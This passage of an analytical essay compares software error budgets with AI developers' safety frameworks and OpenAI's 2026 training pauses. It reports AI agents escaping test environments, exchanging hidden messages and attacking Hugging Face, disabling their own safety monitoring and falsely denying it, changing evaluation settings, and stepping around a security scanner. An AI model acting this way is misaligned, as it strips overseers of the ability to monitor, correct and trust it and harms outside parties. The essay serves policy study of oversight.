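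Expected harm also does not show how bad the worst outcome is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Regulators in other industries more often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

The probabilities in CENTRY come from inference. The program can't observe the AI system's inner workings, so it predicts what the system will do next and measures how far the actual behaviour departs from the prediction. It attributes these departures to hidden levels of risk in the data, hardware or models, and updates its estimates. The starting estimates come from ratings of each part. The program can train on records of controlled experiments, deliberate attacks by testers and past incidents to learn which causes produce which behaviour.

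Such records can cover common failures, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to train on. The program would have to infer the chance of a disaster from smaller failures, and the mining data on Heinrich's triangle suggest that only some kinds of small failure are informative. A dangerous model would also cause no surprise if it behaved exactly as predicted.

Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain assumptions, CENTRY would probably keep a system within its budgets. One assumption is that its estimates of the chance of a violation are accurate, and making them accurate is the hardest part of the problem. Besides the proofs, they give what they call an "illustrative example", and their list of contributions includes no test on a real AI system.

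CENTRY's budget also applies to one system at a time. It would not stop the company in the earlier example from releasing both A and B unless somebody added up the results for all its systems and set a limit on the total.

### What developers commit themselves to

The most detailed comparison of developers' policies comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

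The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, and the standard is deliberately high for such a young industry. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed policy, from the Emirati company G42.

None of the 12 companies stated a maximum acceptable probability of a harm. Several did say what kind of harm they meant:

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
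| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse only |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define |

This is like defining a failed request without saying how many requests may fail. The numbers in the policies describe capabilities. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Stelling and colleagues also found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed.

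Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has no numerical risk limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company used to promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those industry recommendations on its own.

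The new policy requires something close to the measurement that a risk budget needs. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models and some internal ones, and assesses the overall risk. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Such a report could show that A and B are too dangerous together, but the policy sets no limit to compare the total with. Instead, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

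OpenAI has a firmer rule about releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, this requirement also applies during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and senior executives can reject its advice. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

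Companies can also change a threshold as they get close to it. A draft of xAI's policy included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. In August xAI published the final policy without the thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, and the company replaced it with one that referred only to "historical rates".

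Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. Under the July version, AI tools could make research dramatically faster without crossing the threshold if overall progress was not speeding up. The company admits that the threshold is hard to define and publishes a reason for each change. Publishing the reasons makes the changes easier to criticise, but the people who propose the changes also decide whether the company's models are safe enough to release.

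### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some policies let a company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

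In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' policies consider competitors' models. Under Meta's policy, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, either one could enable the catastrophe without the other, so neither would be critical by this definition.

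The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use someone else's model. Suppose ten groups a year would use an unprotected model to plan an attack, and a rival has already released one. If all ten know about it and can easily switch to it, a second unprotected model from a better-known company helps no additional groups. But if three would only have tried the better-known company's model, its release helps those three as well. Williams and colleagues add that attackers may be able to combine two models with different strengths.

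The argument is weaker still for accidents. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. Companies would also find it hard to apply the clauses accurately, because they struggle to measure their own models' capabilities and safeguards and know much less about their rivals'.

In some ways this resembles loosening an SLO. A product team may reasonably consider competitors when it sets a reliability target, since users with no better alternative will put up with more failures. OpenAI's clause is better than a target that a team loosens during a freeze, because OpenAI published the conditions beforehand. But the company decides for itself whether the conditions apply, and will probably have to do so just after a rival's launch, when the pressure to release is greatest.

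More importantly, another website's outage doesn't cause any of Google's requests to fail, whereas the public is exposed to every company's models at once. If all developers shared one risk budget, a rival's reckless release would leave less of it for everyone else. A competitor clause instead lets the other companies take more risk. Several of them could each increase risk by an amount that looked small by comparison, and nobody would be responsible for the total.

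Anthropic had a similar clause until its 2026 rewrite. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when it has strong evidence that all of them have strong safeguards. It makes no such promise for a close race with careless rivals, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors.

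Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. No company can solve this serious problem with its own risk budget. But making the commitment depend on what other developers do leaves it weakest when the total risk is likely to be highest.

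### Whether anyone can measure the risk

An older objection from software engineering would apply even if every company wanted a strict limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing can't show software to be as safe as aviation requires. By the calculation used earlier for nuclear accidents, showing that failures occur less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 if nothing else is known about it.

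The nuclear industry's solution is to work up from the failure rates of individual parts. This is harder to do with software, because a design error is present in every copy. Engineers could run several versions written by different teams, but the teams may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli argued that checking whether the versions fail independently would take impractically long, just as testing the whole system would.

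The objection is stronger for AI models. Developers replace them every few months, so a safe record with one model is only weak evidence about the next. People who want to misuse a model will look for the cases that testers missed. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

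The usual reply is that experts can estimate quantities that nobody can count. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a catastrophe into steps and asking different people to assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to push the final estimate towards a convenient answer.

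Organisers can also check the experts using Roger Cooke's method. They first ask the experts questions to which they already know the answers, then give more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty accurately. This can expose overconfidence, but someone who is good at estimating how often a laboratory procedure fails may be no better than anyone else at predicting an unprecedented attack.

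The result will still be very uncertain. Suppose the experts' best estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each of the five probabilities could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the overall uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√5, or 12, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 117,000 a year. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the errors don't cancel, and the factor is 3^5, or 243.

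Expert estimates therefore don't refute the objection. They can't prove that a model's risk is below 1 in 10,000, but they are better suited to comparing models. If the experts misjudged how many people would attempt an attack, they probably made the same mistake for A and B, so they may still be right that B is about as dangerous as A and that releasing both nearly doubles the risk.

A budget could use this if the company fixed the experts, the questions and the method before it had a model to launch. The company could require the pessimistic end of the range of estimates to stay within the limit. That would also give a product team a reason to pay for better evidence. If a new method then halved the estimates for models that had not changed, the company would halve the budget too, as JPMorgan could have done with its trading limit. The number would work as an agreed rule for when to stop,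 even though it would measure the danger poorly.

### Who should set the limit

At Google a product manager can set the SLO because the product's own users experience the failures. If the target is too low, users complain or leave, which gives the manager a reason to raise it. But an AI model could help cause an epidemic, and the people who die may never have used the model. The developer would suffer too, but it can't lose more than the company is worth, and everyone else's losses could be far greater. The developer therefore has too little reason to be careful, even if its executives are honest and its estimates are good.

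Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. An outside body could also consider benefits that a developer's revenue doesn't reflect, such as scientific discoveries, so its limit would not necessarily be stricter than the developer's own.

Existing rules give a regulator little guidance on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, ranging from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits, but AI regulators may need to because no other industry is very similar.

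Only an outside body could enforce a budget for the whole industry. If the public accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from all AI models and there were ten developers, equal shares would give each 1 in a million. A company can't impose shares on its rivals, and each would have good arguments for a larger share. Anthropic says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

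A regulator would need a lot of expertise to do this. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own risk estimates, because companies have an incentive to submit low ones. The NRC can review a plant's risk model against decades of equipment records, but an AI regulator would have no comparable records.

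So far, the law has let companies choose their own limits. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to fine than one that promised to stay below a specific probability of harm. The law could remove the advantage of making a vague promise by requiring every developer to state a number, even before regulators know enough to choose one.

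## OpenAI's 2026 pauses and who can stop work at an AI developer

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The pauses resembled Google's launch freezes, except that they delayed developing new models as well as releasing them. No agreed numerical threshold triggered either pause. OpenAI stopped after its agents got out of test environments, and it decided for itself when to resume.

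### Warnings before the first pause

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's governance by staff of two advocacy groups, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

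OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. One team noticed the agents' messages in May but didn't understand what they meant. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". A week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The tests were therefore in a hazard state for weeks, as Google's quota system was in 2021. But this time some people knew enough to consider stopping the tests, and they decided not to. A rule that halted the tests until somebody could explain the messages might have prevented the attack.

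### The two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report on the second pause.

| | August | September |
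|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity | A research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and any use of tools by the most capable models |
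| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models, and use of the best ones without tools |
| Condition for resuming | Stricter isolation and monitoring, and more evidence that models behave as intended | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts by testers to break out |

The August pause was one of several restrictions. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the two-week pause. Many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. OpenAI says the new security standards came at "great cost"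 and delayed its research.

OpenAI's August statement doesn't name the person or committee that decided to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that models' capabilities were outstripping safety. Anyone who wanted to stop a run on those grounds would first have to persuade the people who make that judgment.

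The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to its report, "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The company later dated the whole pause from 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the wider halt came only hours after a disclosure on 25 September about agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. Other training may therefore have continued for several days after the incident.

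OpenAI resumed on 1 October, with no live internet access for frontier training. It had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found new ways to escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI doesn't claim the barriers are now impossible to breach.

### What took the place of a number

One of the August triggers was a capability threshold, which OpenAI defines in words. The company's Preparedness Framework didn't specify which safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI had to work out the conditions for resuming while its largest training run was on hold.

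A Google product team knows on the first day of a freeze what failure rate will end it, which makes it hard to relax the condition when a launch is late. OpenAI had no such protection. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, before it had finished rewriting the framework, and the next escape came 23 days later. The September incident may have involved a different run, so the restart wasn't necessarily a mistake. But OpenAI hadn't published its standard for restarting beforehand, so outsiders can't check whether it met that standard.

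A numerical threshold would have been hard to choose. OpenAI could count how often agents break through a barrier, but that count would include both harmless breaks and ones that could lead to an attack on another company. Astra's rating depended on what the model could do, so there was no failure to count.

The September trigger was closer to a rule, although OpenAI still had to decide what to do once it was met. OpenAI's safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so one connection was enough to disprove that assumption. This was in effect an error budget of zero. It was usefully different from Google's zero budgets for privacy breaches and lost data, which are exceeded only after harm has happened, because it was exceeded when the model entered a hazard state, before any known damage.

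OpenAI has since automated part of the decision to stop work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the current rules. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system now alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This may be a response to a kill switch failure in September, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported.

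Another rule, from August, resembles the deadlines at nuclear plants, though it lacks the legal force of a reactor's licence. When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Safety staff therefore don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous. This gives them more leverage than anything else OpenAI has described, though only over that activity.

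OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company would judge whether a model has reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity is a number, but it measures a model's ability rather than the harm it might do. OpenAI has not set the exact threshold.

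Without an agreed limit, two developers can reach opposite conclusions about similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during tests. Yet in August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, because their models and safeguards differ, but they had no common measure for comparing them.

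### Who advises, decides and overrules

Safety specialists at OpenAI have less formal authority than Google's SREs. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group only recommends safeguards, and senior executives can reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions.

OpenAI's newer rules do set a helpful default. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before the public can use it. A product team therefore needs approval for each step, instead of going ahead until somebody objects. How much this helps depends on who can approve each step and how often they refuse.

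The board committee can require OpenAI to halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this power for the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, when the company changed its corporate structure in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This resembles the SREs' experience at Google, but two formal requests are a short record.

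Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is strong enough for its task. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. As of September, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could overrule the company also helped run it. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers. The committee can halt a release and has some right of approval over "safety and security", but it is unclear whether that right extends to a training run, and both 2026 pauses concerned training.

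The commitment to stop is also weaker in law than it looks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with legal requirements, and the company could face penalties under California law for breaking it. Not For Private Gain notes that this framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework still guides its practice, including where that framework goes beyond the law. If so, the main people who could enforce the commitment are the executives who would be breaking it.

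Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep these decisions mostly inside the company. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its current policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto, but only over decisions that rely heavily on a comparison with competitors. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold can't be generally released until an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate.

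Outsiders can overrule a developer, but usually after an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. Such an order would bind OpenAI's executives in a way that no internal group can. But courts are slow, and California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Agents that interfere with their own tests

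Google can call its monitoring neutral because a web server has no influence over how the company counts the server's failures. Product teams may still try to choose a convenient measure, and JPMorgan's traders succeeded in doing so. AI developers have the additional problem that the model they are testing may be able to change the test.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models in its hacking tests got around controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of agents that changed an evaluation's settings. ABC News reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI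 thought the cause might be harmless persistence with a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The agent's motive hardly matters for a safety budget. If an agent switches off its monitor for a day, the company counts no failures that day, and the budget looks healthier. The correction for missed cases would not help, because it assumes that the monitor catches a known share of failures. An agent that behaved well only when it could tell it was being observed would have the same effect.

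One solution is to treat the loss of monitoring as a failure. OpenAI's central control system does this by stopping the output of frontier research models whenever the control system is unavailable. After its 2025 outage, Google chose the opposite for its quota checks, letting requests through if a check fails. Both choices make sense because a search engine that stops answering does more harm than one that briefly ignores a quota, while work with a research model can usually wait.

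Monitoring also has to cover sequences of actions. OpenAI describes a model that deliberately worked around a security scanner during internal use. Each step looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. An error budget based on individual forbidden actions would have missed this. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment because of such incidents and rebuilt its safeguards to examine sequences of actions.

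In 2026, OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape, but the ones that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended those monitors to most uses of its models. It estimates that in research they add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they cover. A product or research team under pressure would have a reason to want that overhead reduced.

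### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators could make the measurement more trustworthy. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees staff-like access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR may publish its findings, but that Anthropic can require it to remove some confidential information.

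The arrangement's first test came soon after, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is relevant to the threshold that Anthropic has revised twice since February. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed.

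Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several possible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. If an engineer had to hide most of the data behind an SLO, a product team would probably dispute the result whenever it blocked a launch.

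OpenAI announced a similar scheme a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An earlier review suggests that such rules need not change the conclusions. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft from a review of the company's methods, and that its findings stayed the same.

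None of these evaluators can stop a training run. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the scheme began that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, answer to a government agency, and a bank can't remove them.

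SE Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator that has no right to stop work can still affect who wins an argument inside the company. A safety team that says a model is dangerous will be more convincing if METR agrees, and executives may hesitate to ignore a warning that METR could publish. Access also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will be vigilant. JPMorgan's main supervisor received reports in 2012 that the bank had breached its limits, and raised no objection.

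At the White House's request, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they will have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

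A company can meet the December deadline without giving its safety team or its auditor the right to stop anything. The White House also seems unlikely to back them in a dispute. Condon reported that when a journalist asked Donald Trump in September about AI risks, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### Resignations and open letters

SREs at Google can leave a badly run service for another team, and they are scarce enough that developers care about losing them. Safety researchers are scarce too, and in 2026 several used their departures to put pressure on their employers.

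Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that public attention to the danger then rose sharply. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he left, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Its head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

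A safety researcher can embarrass a company by resigning publicly, but only once. An SRE who transfers to another Google team can still work on reliability, whereas a safety researcher who leaves a developer loses access to its models and any say in its next decision. The researchers most willing to object may be the first to leave, which would give their more cautious colleagues less support. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave.

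Staff can also act together without resigning. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. The letter may have contributed, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, and the executives may already have agreed with their staff.

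The signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to stop working. If they had written to their employers, saying what they would refuse to do and under what conditions, the letter would have been much closer to the SREs' threat. It could also have served as an advance agreement if the companies had accepted it before a particular model was ready.

### Whether safety staff can hand anything back

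When SREs return a service to its developers, the developers have to answer the pager at night. But if safety staff stopped reviewing a product, the product team's work would usually get easier. A chatbot can answer customers even if nobody has tested what information about weapons it can provide, and if it helps someone cause harm, the victims may be strangers to both teams.

The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the duty to investigate alarms within 30 minutes, which the research team shares with the safety and security teams. If the safety team withdrew its help, researchers would have to clear every alarm alone or lose their training time. They would have a strong reason to build models that set off fewer alarms, just as developers at Google have a reason to build services that rarely fail. But they would also have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, so someone else would have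 to control it.

Safety staff could gain similar leverage over training by refusing to sign a safety case. OpenAI argued in September that developers should require these structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A refusal would stop the run if only an independent safety team could approve the documents, but would only delay it if managers could ask a more agreeable colleague instead. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, quickly approved a model that was convenient for the bank.

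The engineers who carry out a training run are the people whose absence would stop it, and many of them may share the safety team's worries. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some thought training should stop. With those engineers' support, a safety team would have leverage even without a formal right to stop work. But AI developers reward engineers largely for building better models, and as AI does more of the training of its successors, a company will need the cooperation of fewer engineers.
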